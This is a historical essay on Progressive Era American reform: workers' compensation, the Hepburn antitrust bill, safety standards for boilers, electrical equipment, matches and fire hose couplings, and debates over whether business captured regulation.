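*Origins of Workers' Compensation* (Aldrich, 2001), a review of Fishback and Kantor's book, called their analysis compelling. The weakest part of the analysis may be the union result, because they had no direct count of union members in each state. They instead estimated union strength from the state's mix of industries and each industry's national unionization rate, so the measure might reflect other features of those industries.

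Workers had good reason to want compensation, because payments rose sharply. In Wisconsin, employers paid injured workers about 25 cents for every $100 of payroll in 1906, and 82 cents under the compensation system in 1913. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) estimates that payments rose by 75 to 200 percent as a share of payroll. Employers as a group therefore paid out more than they had before. Rothbard made a different comparison, arguing that compensation would cost employers far less than the liability laws that unions were seeking, and he may be right about some firms.

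Employers recovered part of the cost of compensation by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared hourly pay before and after the laws in three dangerous industries, allowing for changes in product prices, skill levels and regional labor markets. Their data covered coal in 23 states from 1911 to 1922, lumber in 23 states in selected years from 1910 to 1923, and union contracts in the building trades in 77 cities. When a compensation law took effect, pay fell by about 2.2 percent in coal and 1.6 percent in lumber. In the unionized building trades, it fell by 0.3 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

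Those percentages are small because the expected benefits were small relative to a year's pay, but the wage cuts were large relative to the benefits. In the main estimate, coal miners lost about $1.72 in wages for each extra dollar of benefits they could expect, roughly what it cost their employers to insure that dollar. Lumber workers lost between 69 cents and $1.04. If other industries were similar, nonunion workers, who made up about 90 percent of the labor force, paid for much of the reform themselves. Few reformers had presented it that way, although one Washington employer predicted it in a newspaper in 1911.

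Compensation could still be a good deal for a worker who paid for it, because accident insurance was hard to buy. Only 10 percent of the working-class households in a federal survey of 1917 to 1919 had an accident policy. Aetna limited death benefits to as little as $250 for coal miners but offered physicians up to $10,000. Families saved for accidents instead, and Fishback and Kantor found that they saved less where accident benefits were higher.

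Commercial insurers gained from the change. Their income from workmen's compensation policies rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, far more than the estimated $41.5 million they lost in liability premiums. But their support did not extend to state insurance funds, which they fought bitterly. Seven states set up funds as monopolies, and ten more set up funds that competed with private companies.

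### Did the laws make work safer?

Reformers expected that employers who paid for every injury would try harder to prevent them. Fishback and Kantor's review of the research suggests that this happened in some industries but not in others.

For manufacturing, the economist James Chelius studied fatal machinery accidents, most of which happened at work, using death records from 26 states between 1900 and 1940. He found that death rates fell after states adopted compensation. David Buffum later reanalyzed the data with more control variables and found a smaller effect, which he could not distinguish from zero in some versions of the analysis.

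The results for coal mining were worse. Fishback's study of 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 associated compensation laws with a 28 percent increase in the fatal accident rate, and Buffum's separate estimate was 19 percent. Better reporting might explain some of the increase, but deaths are hard to hide. Fishback and Kantor suggest that factories and mines differed in who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could fit guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could watch the whole floor. Miners worked in scattered rooms underground and were paid by the ton, so stopping to prop the roof cost them money. With compensation guaranteed, some miners probably took more risks, and paying the claims cost the company less than hiring enough supervisors to stop them.

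The laws therefore constrained employers more in some industries than in others. Many manufacturers seem to have spent more on safety than they otherwise would have, while nonunion coal operators passed on the cost of the laws, and more men died in their mines.

### The Hepburn bill

The federation turned to antitrust law in the same years. Because the Sherman Act was so vague, large companies wanted to know in advance which mergers and agreements the government would allow. In October 1907 the federation held a national conference on trusts in Chicago. An earlier conference there, in 1899, had ended without a policy. This time the organizers mostly invited people who already favored business-friendly regulation, according to *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation* (Hutchison, 2017). The conference asked Congress to create a commission to study trusts. Low and Ralph Easley, the federation's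 founder, decided to skip the study and write a bill.

The drafting committee brought together Wall Street, the Roosevelt administration and the labor leaders Gompers and Mitchell. Francis Stetson and Victor Morawetz, corporate lawyers with ties to J. P. Morgan, did most of the writing. Under the early drafts, a company could register with the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency that investigated large firms, by disclosing its finances and structure. It could then submit a planned merger or agreement for approval, which would protect it from later prosecution. Companies that did not register would still risk prosecution under the Sherman Act. Unions could be fully exempt from the act if they made certain disclosures about their organization.

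The bargain seemed to give every party something, but even its drafters did not keep to it. In February 1908 Stetson and Morawetz submitted a version that would have limited prosecution to "unreasonable" agreements, even for companies that refused to register. The administration rejected it because firms would then have had little reason to register. Roosevelt instead added stricter registration requirements and a larger federal role in company decisions. Representative William Hepburn of Iowa introduced the result in Congress that spring.

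Smaller firms reacted furiously to the bill. The anti-union National Association of Manufacturers led 130 commercial associations against it. The association supported federal chartering in principle but objected to exempting unions from the antitrust law, and its members feared that the government would protect the big trusts at their expense. The House committee received more than 100 letters and telegrams, most of them hostile to the union provision. The American Antitrust League also attacked the bill. It liked the protection for unions but thought the bill gave large corporations too much freedom to merge.

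Roosevelt saw that he could not get the version he wanted and lost interest. By late spring the bill had stalled in the House Judiciary Committee. In January 1909 the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected it, likening the president's proposed power to excuse violations to the claims of James II, the English king overthrown in 1688.

Hutchison concludes that the bill's favorable treatment of unions probably did more than anything else to sink it. He argues that it also failed because some supporters hoped to restrain large corporations while others hoped to protect them. Low told Roosevelt that the large interests were still loyal and that the objections came from the "mercantile element". This was too optimistic, since even the Morgan lawyers had doubts about how much control Roosevelt had added.

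It is also unclear how much the bill would have constrained the companies that wanted it. The Bureau of Corporations was already running an informal version. Several large firms, many under Morgan control, let the bureau see their internal records. If it found a violation, it warned the company privately and gave it time to change its practices before any prosecution. A formal system could have been stricter, particularly with Roosevelt's additions, but it might also have protected the same firms better from prosecution.

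After the Hepburn bill's defeat, the federation began to promote an interstate trade commission, an idea suggested by Andrew Carnegie and the railroad executive Melville Ingalls. Rothbard sees this as the beginning of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress created in 1914. The federation was certainly early, but Congress acted six years and two presidents after the Hepburn bill, so the federation's campaign explains the commission's creation only in part, at most.

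### Unions in members' own plants

Persuading employers to accept unions was closer to the federation's original purpose. Its Trade Agreements Department, which Mitchell and a coal company executive led for its first four years, helped arrange contracts in New York's clothing trades, in newspapers and in soft coal. Employers in those industries already had a reason to negotiate, because strikes hurt them and the unions were fairly strong.

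Several of the federation's most powerful members, including Perkins, Cyrus McCormick of International Harvester and Elbert Gary of U.S. Steel, approved of unions in general but resisted them in their own companies. Union leaders had backed Belmont for the federation's presidency, but he refused to deal with unions on his subway. These employers did support the federation's Welfare Department, which encouraged companies to offer benefits and services that would make workers feel loyal to the firm. The department had 500 employer members by 1911. Joining committed a company to very little, and the company could run its welfare program without giving workers any say in it.

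The federation had no way to discipline a member who praised collective bargaining and refused to practice it. If it had expelled Gary or Belmont, it would have lost money and influence, and no law required them to bargain. The labor members could penalize the federation by leaving. In 1911 the United Mine Workers convention ruled that nobody could belong to both the union and the federation. Mitchell, who had stepped down as the union's president in 1908, gave up his federation post to stay in the union.

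The miners acted as a counterweight, an organized group with opposing interests that can penalize a coalition or leave it publicly. Their exit embarrassed the large employers and hurt the federation's claim to speak for labor, but it cost the employers little money and didn't change how U.S. Steel or the subway treated unions. Labor's walkout was also only partial, since Gompers remained first vice president until his death in 1924.

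### Health insurance and the federation's decline

The American Association for Labor Legislation, an academics' group that had also campaigned for accident compensation, then drafted a model bill for compulsory health insurance. Employers, workers and the state would share the cost of medical care and sick pay. This time the federation opposed the plan, as did Gompers, who distrusted compulsory state insurance and wanted workers to win benefits through their unions. California voters rejected a health insurance amendment in 1918, and a New York bill passed the state senate in 1919 but died in the assembly. No state enacted the plan.

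Health insurance offered the main interest groups a much worse deal than accident compensation had. A worker with pneumonia could rarely sue his employer, so employers had no rising legal costs to escape. Insurers stood to lose business because the proposed plan included a funeral benefit. Two-thirds of the working-class households in the 1917–19 federal survey already held small "industrial" life policies, which paid an average of $138, about the price of a burial. Doctors increasingly opposed the plan, and once the United States entered World War I, it was easy to attack as a German import.

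The federation never regained its earlier influence. The University of Maryland history describes its first decade and a half as its most active period, although Easley kept it going until he died in 1939 and his widow ran it briefly after that. Its interests also shifted. The later chapters of Marguerite Green's 1956 book on the federation and the labor movement cover the fight against radicals and a return to laissez-faire, according to the table of contents that *全国市民連盟と福利厚生（上）* (伊藤, 2021) gives in Japanese translation.

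### What made compensation different

The clearest difference is that doing nothing about injuries had become expensive for employers in most industries. Juries, judges and new liability laws were raising the cost of accidents for large and small manufacturers alike. Antitrust prosecution mainly worried big combinations, and small manufacturers gained little from a system for approving mergers, while courts were not penalizing employers who refused to recognize a union.

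Compensation was also easier to adjust until most opponents dropped out. Legislatures excluded farm workers, which left farmers largely indifferent, and most states exempted very small firms. In Missouri, determined damage-suit lawyers stayed outside the bargain and helped delay the law for years. The Hepburn bill's drafters had less room to maneuver because they needed the union exemption to keep Gompers's support, and that exemption was what most enraged manufacturers. The compensation campaign could also start with a weak law and improve it, as it did in Minnesota. It could fail in one state and still succeed in another, whereas the antitrust bill had to get through a single Congress.

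The federation may not deserve much credit for injury compensation, its one great success. Fishback and Kantor's statistical analysis doesn't measure the federation's activity, so it can't show whether the federation's model bill sped up adoption. In New York, years of union pressure for stronger liability laws led to the state commission that studied compensation in 1909. The federation had hoped to prevent such laws, but they did much to persuade employers to accept compensation. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had helped defeat the federation's antitrust bill in 1908, endorsed workmen's compensation in 1911. It was no friendlier to the federation by then, but its members were facing more lawsuits.

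## How did private safety standards become rules that everyone had to follow?

Employers accepted injury compensation because lawsuits had made the old system expensive, but the people responsible for dangerous products and factories did not always face that kind of pressure. Engineers, insurers and reformers could agree on a safe way to build a boiler or a fire hose, though nobody had to follow a private standard. Some standards became compulsory within about a decade. Another gained the force of federal law only in the late twentieth century, and in 2004 still fewer than half of the largest American cities fully used the standard for fire hydrants.

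### Boilers

A steam boiler holds pressurized water well above its normal boiling point. If the shell tears, much of the water turns to steam at once, and the blast can bring down a building. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Typical working pressures had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and many owners raised them further to get more work from the machine. Inspections were random and there were no operating guidelines, according to a contractor's account, J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015).

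At 7:50 a.m. on March 20, 1905, the boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. The roof and the four floors collapsed, trapping survivors under timber and heavy machinery while the building burned, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). ASME puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured, though it dates the explosion to March 10. Earlier explosions had mostly attracted local attention, but this one caused a public outcry.

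Massachusetts responded with a 1907 law that set up a Board of Boiler Rules, chaired by the state's chief boiler inspector, with members from the boiler makers, the insurers, the businesses that used boilers and the engineers who ran them. The board's rules covered materials, construction and the maximum pressure a boiler could carry. State inspectors checked the boilers, except where an insurance company already did so. Owners could not legally run a boiler that failed inspection.

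Ohio passed a similar law in 1911. Boiler makers now risked having to follow different rules in each state, and that year ASME appointed a committee to write a code that every state could use. The society published it in 1915, and boiler makers campaigned for states to adopt it. In 1919, a group of chief inspectors formed a national board so that inspectors in one state could accept a boiler that another state had approved. Most states eventually wrote the code into law.

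Massachusetts had compulsory rules about eight years before ASME's engineers published their private code. ASME attributes the code to the government's reluctance to regulate industry, which was true of Congress but not of Massachusetts. The engineers added a single text for the whole country, and manufacturers had good reason to support it because one strict rule was easier to follow than several. The code became a public standard that officials enforced even on manufacturers with no connection to ASME, and it long outlived the people who wrote it.

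### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers had a more direct interest in safety than engineers did, because they paid when a building burned. In 1892 the companies due to insure the Chicago World's Fair considered refusing because builders had run miles of new electrical wiring close to flammable walls of jute and plaster. Local insurers sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who did inspections for Boston's fire insurers, and they wrote the policies partly because of his inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organization's authorized history.

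Merrill had already asked his Boston employers to pay for a laboratory that would test electrical equipment before it went on sale, and they had turned him down. Chicago's insurers were more receptive. He started with about $350 worth of equipment in a room above the stable of the insurers' fire patrol. The laboratory became a corporation in 1901, and in 1903 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, gave it money to expand.

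In a 1912 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), the association's president, George Babb, said the insurers had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends. He said manufacturers paid roughly what it cost to test their products.

Underwriters Laboratories had a reason to be lenient because its customers wanted their equipment to pass, but the insurers who had funded it would have to pay for the fires if its engineers passed bad equipment. In *A Symbol of Safety*, Brearley (1923) wrote that the insurers founded the laboratory out of "pure self-interest". His book should be read with some caution, because Underwriters Laboratories held the copyright and he clearly admired the laboratory. He says that when a manufacturer gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each after his device passed, they turned the watches in and Merrill made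 the man take them back.

The insurers' interest is better evidence of strictness than the watches are, but that interest had limits. Insurers need not lose money on a steady, predictable number of fires, because they can set premiums to cover the losses.

A manufacturer submitted samples, and the engineers treated them as badly as they thought anyone might in use. They struck sprinkler heads with hammers, threw them on cement floors and exposed them to acid fumes. A council of outside experts then reviewed the engineers' report. If the council approved, an inspector visited the factory with a handbook written for that product, and the manufacturer received labels only for goods that matched the tested sample. Inspectors sometimes made later visits without warning. The label certified that a product met an adequate standard, not necessarily the highest attainable one.

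Merrill thought the factory visits were essential. In a 1914 talk reprinted by Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, he said it was a fallacy to judge everything a factory made by tests on a sample. By then his inspectors were working at about 1,000 factories, and manufacturers had used some 40 million labels in the previous year. Brearley describes a company with twelve labeled plants that believed its own rules were stricter than the laboratory's and thought the visits were unnecessary. Merrill's inspectors found that some of the plants were using the wrong test methods and that none of the company's own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing these problems took three years.

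A manufacturer that refused to take part lost sales. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer assured bidders that it was approved. When the buyer discovered that it was not, the auctioneer had to put it up again, and the best bid was four dollars. For some products, insurance costs also mattered. Insurers gave large premium reductions to buildings with approved automatic sprinklers, and they had approved only about fifteen of the hundreds of types submitted.

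Some manufacturers resisted. Makers of rubber-covered wire argued with the laboratory for five years before they agreed on a standard. Fire hose was even harder to standardize. City politicians had long used hose contracts for graft, and in a 1908 fire at New York's Parker Building, 42 lengths of hose burst under the water pressure. Three firemen died, and Brearley partly blames the hose.

In December 1911 the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, a hose maker, sued the insurers' association, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade. The following April a judge struck out some of the allegations and let others stand. The company was a hold-out, a firm that stays outside a coalition or refuses its terms, and its lawsuit is decent evidence that the standard imposed a real constraint. Its complaint also had some substance, because competing insurers had jointly created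 a body that could make a product much harder to sell, and no voter or legislature had given them that power.

The insurers could make refusal expensive, and federal workplace rules eventually made it illegal for many products. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once named Underwriters Laboratories and another testing body, Factory Mutual, in 23 provisions of its rules. In 1988 the agency replaced the two names with "nationally recognized testing laboratory" so that other laboratories could qualify, as OSHA's *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* explains. Most electrical equipment used in workplaces must now have approval from a recognized laboratory, according to OSHA. Proposals to have auditors or insurers check AI developers sometimes cite this history.

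### White phosphorus matches

Workers who made matches with white phosphorus could develop "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed the jawbone. Many European countries had banned the matches, and a 1906 treaty committed its signers to do the same. American doctors tended to think the disease did not occur in the United States. Alice Hamilton, a physician who studied industrial diseases, recalled medical men assuring her that American match factories were too clean for it.

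John B. Andrews of the American Association for Labor Legislation proved them wrong by investigating the factories. According to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017), Hamilton remembered him showing her a report of more than 150 cases in 1908. The encyclopedia article *Phossy jaw* instead dates the start of his inquiry to 1909 and puts the number at more than 100. The federal Bureau of Labor published the findings state by state in BLS (1910), along with the texts of the British ban and the international treaty.

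Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, found that nearly all the interested parties supported a legal ban on the matches but that no state wanted to act first. A state that acted alone would have put its own match factories at a disadvantage, because factories elsewhere could go on making the cheaper product. The association therefore needed a national law.

A ban also required a substitute that every manufacturer could use. A safe chemical, phosphorus sesquisulfide, was available, but the Diamond Match Company held the American patent on matches made with it. A ban would have left Diamond's competitors dependent on it for a license. President William Howard Taft publicly asked the company to release the patent, and it did so on January 28, 1911, according to Appalachian History.

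On April 9, 1912, Congress passed a tax of two cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches made after July 1, 1913. The tax would have added ten cents to a box of 500. Congress used its taxing power because its power to regulate match factories directly was in doubt. The law also banned imports from July 1, 1913, and exports a year later. Any manufacturer still making the matches had to register, post a bond, keep books, put up signs and buy tax stamps, under the provisions collected in *White Phosphorus Matches*. Federal tax collectors checked compliance. No manufacturer could expect to sell many matches at those prices, and production ended.

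The 1996 review *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* credits the association's investigation and lobbying, Hamilton's studies and the availability of the substitute. All of these probably mattered, but the problem was also unusually easy to solve because it involved one ingredient in one product, made in a few factories, and a replacement was ready. Diamond made a real concession by giving up the patent, but the tax probably cost the company little because it already had the safer match. As with the steel companies that already had compensation plans, the law demanded more of smaller competitors.

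### The Consumers' League label

The National Consumers' League tried to improve factory conditions without legislation. Its method came from New York, where the local league published a "White List" of stores that met its "Standard of a Fair House". The standard included equal pay for women for work of equal value, at least six dollars a week for experienced adult women, compensation for overtime and a ban on employing children under fourteen. The list grew from eight stores to forty in about ten years.

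When the league removed a store from its list, members moved their accounts elsewhere and told the store why. Florence Kelley wrote in *The Consumers' League*, an article from about 1901, that no store had been willing to stay off the list after being on it.

The national League, formed in 1899, applied the idea to manufacturers. It started with women's white muslin underwear, because women bought all of it and about 97 percent of the factory workers were women and girls. A manufacturer that wanted the League's label signed a contract to do all work on its own premises, which ruled out sending sewing to families in crowded tenements. The company also could not employ anyone under sixteen or require more than ten hours a day or sixty a week, and it had to obey its state's factory law. By 1903 the League also prohibited overtime.

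Vose's *The National Consumers' League and the Brandeis Brief* describes how the League checked factories. Before awarding the label, a League agent visited the factory and asked the local board of health and the state factory inspector for reports. The contract carried a penalty, and the agent returned from time to time. On paper this was a serious system, similar to the one Underwriters Laboratories introduced a few years later.

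Kelley counted only eighteen factories authorized to use the label, in six states and all in one trade. In New York alone, nearly twenty thousand groups of garment workers held licenses to sew in tenement houses. Some of the best-known stores were missing from the White List, and she expected conditions there to remain far below the standard until shoppers in general felt responsible for them. A manufacturer that refused the label lost the business of League members, but most shoppers were not members.

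Insurance helps explain the difference between the League's label and the Underwriters label. A fire insurer that knew a building had bad sprinklers would charge more, whatever the owner thought about safety. No company stood to lose money if a girl in an underwear factory worked twelve hours, so the League had to rely on the conscience of individual customers. The factories that signed up may also have been close to the standard already, in which case the label did more to identify decent employers than to improve the others. Its use declined after 1917, and a union label generally replaced it, according to Vose.

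The League had turned to legislation well before then. It drafted model laws on working hours, night work and child labor, and added one on minimum wages in 1910. Massachusetts enacted a minimum wage law in 1912, and twelve other states and the District of Columbia soon passed essentially the same bill. Kelley had been Illinois's chief factory inspector and knew that a law without enforcement could be as ineffective as a pledge. She complained that no state had enough inspectors to enforce its child labor laws and that Pennsylvania regularly attempted only one inspection a year. The League campaigned for more inspectors, including women.

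It also had to defend the laws in court. When an employer challenged Oregon's ten-hour limit for women, Kelley and her colleague Josephine Goldmark asked the lawyer Louis Brandeis, Goldmark's brother-in-law, to help the state. Brandeis wanted published facts from factory inspectors, physicians and others with expert knowledge of how long hours affected women, and he gave Goldmark two weeks to find them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Muller v. Oregon* in 1908.

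Minimum wage laws fared worse. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down the District of Columbia's law, and the constitutionality of such laws remained in doubt until the late 1930s. Legislation could reach employers who would never have applied for a label, but in this case the League needed more than two decades to secure it.

### Fire hose couplings

Fire hoses screw onto hydrants and onto one another, and two couplings will not join if they differ in diameter or threads per inch. Hydrant makers patented their designs, including the threads, and the differences protected them from competition, according to Seck and Evans (2004), in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*. A city could therefore have hydrants that a neighboring city's firefighters could not use.

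The fire chiefs knew for decades that cities used incompatible couplings. Fire engines from other cities could not connect during Boston's great fire of 1872, and the chiefs' first national convention, in 1873, called for a uniform coupling. In 1875 they chose a standard with eight threads to the inch, but three years later they admitted that cities had not adopted it. They changed the standard to six threads in 1879 and to seven and a half in 1891.

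The federal Bureau of Standards' 1914 circular, *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service*, quotes a series of resolutions that had little effect. In 1890 one speaker argued that agreeing on a single thread size mattered far more than exactly what that size was.

On February 7, 1904, a fire started in Baltimore's business district, burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings over some seventy blocks. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The Bureau of Standards reported that crews from Philadelphia and New York had the same problem, although Seck and Evans note that some visiting companies could connect. A Bureau employee found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling in use across the country. The Merchants and Miners' Transportation Company, whose ships carried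 five different connections for use in East Coast ports, asked the federal government to investigate and suggest legislation.

This time the standard itself was well designed. In 1905 a committee of the National Fire Protection Association settled on seven and a half threads to the inch for the ordinary 2½-inch hose. The Bureau of Standards thought six threads would be stronger, but cities could cheaply recut many couplings with seven or eight threads to fit the new size. As a result, more than 70 percent of the 2½-inch couplings known to be in use could be made to work with the standard.

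Converting to the standard was not especially expensive. St. Louis replaced more than 11,000 hydrant outlets at an average of $2.82 each, or about $31,000 in all, and changed its hose couplings for $1 apiece. The insurers' association, the waterworks engineers and the fire chiefs all endorsed the standard. By 1914, according to the Bureau, no organization had refused to approve it.

By then only 287 of about 8,000 cities and towns were using it, including some that had only adapted their old equipment. In 1917, 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard, but only 390 were using it. The number reached 700 in 1924. Some cities switched only after a major fire of their own.

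A hundred years after the Baltimore fire, Seck and Evans of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Bureau's successor, examined hydrants in the 48 largest American cities. Only 18 cities had hydrants that fully met the standard, with both the smaller outlets for hoses and the larger outlet that feeds a fire engine. Another 22 had only standard hose outlets, and three had only the standard engine outlet. Chicago, Phoenix, San Francisco, Columbus and Cleveland had neither. The Bureau had warned in 1914 that New York might not want to change because it had so much eight-thread equipment, and in 2004 the city's hose outlets still had eight threads.

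It was difficult to find out which cities had adopted the standard, because no central record of hydrants existed. Most of the data came from a hydrant manufacturer's files, which the researchers checked by writing to each city's fire chief. Even a city that appeared to have adopted the standard could have incompatible hydrants. The Bureau's 1914 list of places that used the standard or could adapt to it included Oakland, San Francisco and Columbus. But when fire swept the Oakland hills in October 1991, engines from nearby departments with standard 2½-inch couplings could not connect to Oakland's 3-inch hydrants. The fire killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,450 houses. It is hard to say how much of the damage the mismatch caused, because there were several other problems and a strong wind was driving the fire. Oakland replaced its hydrants afterward.

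Cities had less reason to convert than these fires suggest, because engines can carry adapters. The fire chiefs had recommended this since 1873, and departments near a boundary between two systems commonly do it. Adapters work for ordinary calls for help, but they make it easier to postpone a permanent fix, and an engine from farther away may not carry the right adapter.

Capable engineers wrote both the boiler code and the coupling standard after famous disasters, and both had broad professional support. But Massachusetts could forbid factory owners to run boilers that broke the rules, and it had inspectors to find violations. The coupling standard had no inspectors, and the organizations that endorsed it had no authority over city governments. Boiler makers also wanted uniform rules so that they could sell the same product in every state, while a hydrant maker with its own patented thread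 could expect repeat business from any city that kept it. As early as 1878, the fire chiefs resolved to ask Congress for a bill to enforce a standard coupling "under suitable penalties", but Congress never passed one.

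## Whom did business-backed reform serve?

Several of the safety rules that became law, including the boiler code and the match tax, also suited leading companies in the industries they covered. In the 1960s, several historians argued that Progressive reform as a whole had worked this way. They saw widespread capture, in which the interests a rule or agency is meant to restrain end up controlling it.

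Their argument is convincing about who the reformers were and who paid for their research, but less convincing about why the laws passed. The evidence on how much harm the public suffered is mixed.

### Kolko, Weinstein and their critics

Gabriel Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) made the boldest case that federal regulation served big business. Kolko thought the trusts were weaker than they looked, whereas historians had usually explained regulation as a response to their power. In his account, the mergers around 1900 had not ended competition, U.S. Steel was losing market share to smaller rivals, and the biggest firms turned to Washington for the stability they had failed to achieve on their own. A pamphlet from the British Association for American Studies (BAAS 1979) summarizes the skeptics' view of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve Board.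 These skeptics held that business had been the main beneficiary of the Progressive movement and its most effective part.

James Weinstein's *The Corporate Ideal in the Liberal State* (1968) focuses on the National Civic Federation, whose leaders Weinstein thought were more farsighted than most businessmen. In his account, they were willing to accept accident compensation, conservative unions and government commissions because these concessions made socialism less attractive and left the large corporations in place. Rothbard's chapter for the Mises Institute draws heavily on Weinstein, although Weinstein was a socialist and Rothbard wanted almost no government.

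Kolko and Weinstein relied a good deal on showing that large firms had supported a reform. This evidence is ambiguous, because a company that expects regulation anyway may endorse the mildest bill available. The failure of the federation's 1908 antitrust bill is also awkward for their argument, since some of the best-connected men in the country had drafted it.

In *Roots of Reform* (1999), Elizabeth Sanders studied Congress rather than corporate leaders. She found that representatives of the farming regions of the South and West supplied most of the votes for railroad regulation, antitrust law and banking reform, often with help from labor districts. The industrial Northeast supplied most of the opposition. Farmers' representatives generally wanted Congress to write specific prohibitions into law, but they often had to settle for commissions with broad discretion, which gave business another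 chance to influence the outcome.

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) argues that officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture built reputations for competence and won support from many different groups, which let them gain powers that organized business opposed. In 1910, for example, Congress let the Post Office open savings banks over bankers' objections. The Interior Department never built such a reputation and had much less independence.

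William Novak's *New Democracy* (2022) describes a broad movement of lawyers, economists and legislators for the "social control" of business. They extended the old legal idea that government may regulate the prices and services of private businesses that greatly affect the public. They used utility regulation as their model for other industries.

Sanders and Novak weaken Kolko's account of where the laws came from. They do less to answer his suspicion about the results, because an industry can take over a law that its opponents demanded. Carpenter's comparison suggests that whether this happens depends partly on the agency.

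### Who the city reformers were

The capture argument is easier to check in cities, where historians can look up the reformers by name. In *The Politics of Reform in Municipal Government in the Progressive Era*, Samuel Hays (1964) complained that other historians had believed what reformers said about themselves, or had called them middle class without asking whether their opponents were middle class too.

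Hays traced the 745 members of Pittsburgh's two main reform groups, the Civic Club and the Voters' League, through city directories, social registers and newspaper clippings. Sixty-five percent appeared in upper-class directories that listed only 2 percent of the city's families. Just over half were bankers and corporate officials or their wives, including the presidents of fourteen large banks. The rest were professionals such as doctors, lawyers, ministers and engineers. Few came from old families, and most of the wealthy ones owed their position to industries that had grown up since 1870.

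The reformers wanted to replace officials quite unlike themselves. Pittsburgh's city council and school boards had 387 members just before the rules changed in 1911. Only 24 percent had managerial, professional or banking jobs. Two-thirds were clerks, skilled or unskilled workers, or small businessmen such as grocers and saloonkeepers. The Voters' League argued that year that laborers, clerks and small shopkeepers could not run a school system properly, "no matter how honest" they were.

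The state legislature then replaced Pittsburgh's council of 27, elected by ward, with a council of nine representing the whole city. Voters had no say on the new charter. The governor appointed the first council, which had six prominent businessmen, two doctors and one official of the steelworkers' union. Judges chose a new school board of fifteen, with ten businessmen, a doctor, three women active in upper-class charities and another official of the same union. Neither body included a small shopkeeper or clerk.

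This is strong evidence about who wanted the change but weaker evidence about what citywide elections did, because that first council was not elected. Hays's other main case shows that the reformers could miscalculate. In Des Moines, the Commercial Club organized a campaign for the commission plan, and voters narrowly approved it in June 1907. Upper-income wards strongly supported the plan, and lower-income wards opposed it. The club's allies then put up a "businessman's slate" for the new commission, and one of them told a labor audience that it represented workers "better than you do yourself". In March 1908, voters elected the entire opposing slate.

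Hays knew that other groups often adapted to the new charters and regained influence, but he thought business and professional leaders had usually gained power and had intended to. He cites, for example, a retired admiral who told the National Municipal League in 1907 that a man paying $5,000 in taxes cared more about his town than a man who paid none.

### What changed in 455 cities

Even if Hays is right about power, that does not settle whether ordinary residents ended up poorer. *When Progressives Took Power* (Carreri, Payson and Thompson, 2023) studies 455 cities from 1900 to 1940, 186 of which adopted a commission or council-manager charter in that period. Many of the new charters also introduced citywide elections and ballots without party labels, so the study measures the combined effect of these changes.

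Carreri and colleagues compared the change in each reformed city with the change over the same years in cities that never reformed. The earnings gap between native-born and immigrant residents was already widening in the cities that later reformed, so the researchers gave more weight to unreformed cities whose earlier trends matched. Without this weighting, the estimated effect on that gap would have been twice as large.

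The census did not collect data on wages until 1940. For earlier years, the study predicted the earnings of men aged 19 to 50 from their occupation, age and region. The table gives the main estimates.

| Outcome | Change after reform | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout, congressional elections | −2.0 percentage points | Yes |
| Turnout, presidential elections | −2.2 percentage points | Yes |
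| Earnings, business occupations | +0.6% | Yes |
| Earnings, other occupations | −0.7% | Borderline |
| Earnings, Black residents | −1.5% | Borderline |
| Earnings, immigrants and their children | −1.0% | Borderline |
| Earnings, native-born residents | −0.2% | No |
| Total city spending (121 cities) | +2.2% | No |

The earnings gap between white and Black residents grew by about 4 percent of its average size, and the gap between business and other occupations by about 3 percent. Reformed cities did not grow faster, and disadvantaged groups did not clearly lose city jobs. Spending on schools, police, parks and other services showed no consistent change, although reformers had promised to save money.

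These results fit Hays's account of politics better than a story of economic plunder. Voting fell at the first election after reform and kept falling, but the study cannot show which residents stopped voting because its turnout figures cover whole counties in national elections. Nobody has comparable figures for city elections. The earnings measure registers a man's move from laborer to clerk, but it would miss a pay cut for laborers in one city. The budgets also do not show which neighborhoods got the new pavements, and case studies suggest that reform governments often neglected poor neighborhoods.

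Civil service rules may have harmed immigrants less than the history of New York or Chicago suggests. *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform* used records of municipal employees from 1850 to 1940 and found no sign that immigrants' share of city jobs fell after reform. Irish immigrants gained substantially, mostly in blue-collar jobs in small and medium-sized cities.

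### Samuel Insull and the utility commissions

The commissions that regulated electricity, gas and streetcars are probably the best test of the capture argument, because an industry leader asked for them years before reformers wrote the laws. Around 1900, a utility needed a franchise, which was a city's permission to use its streets for a fixed term. Corrupt officials could threaten to let in a competitor unless the company paid them. Customers complained of high rates and poor service, and more than 230 cities and towns set up their own systems.

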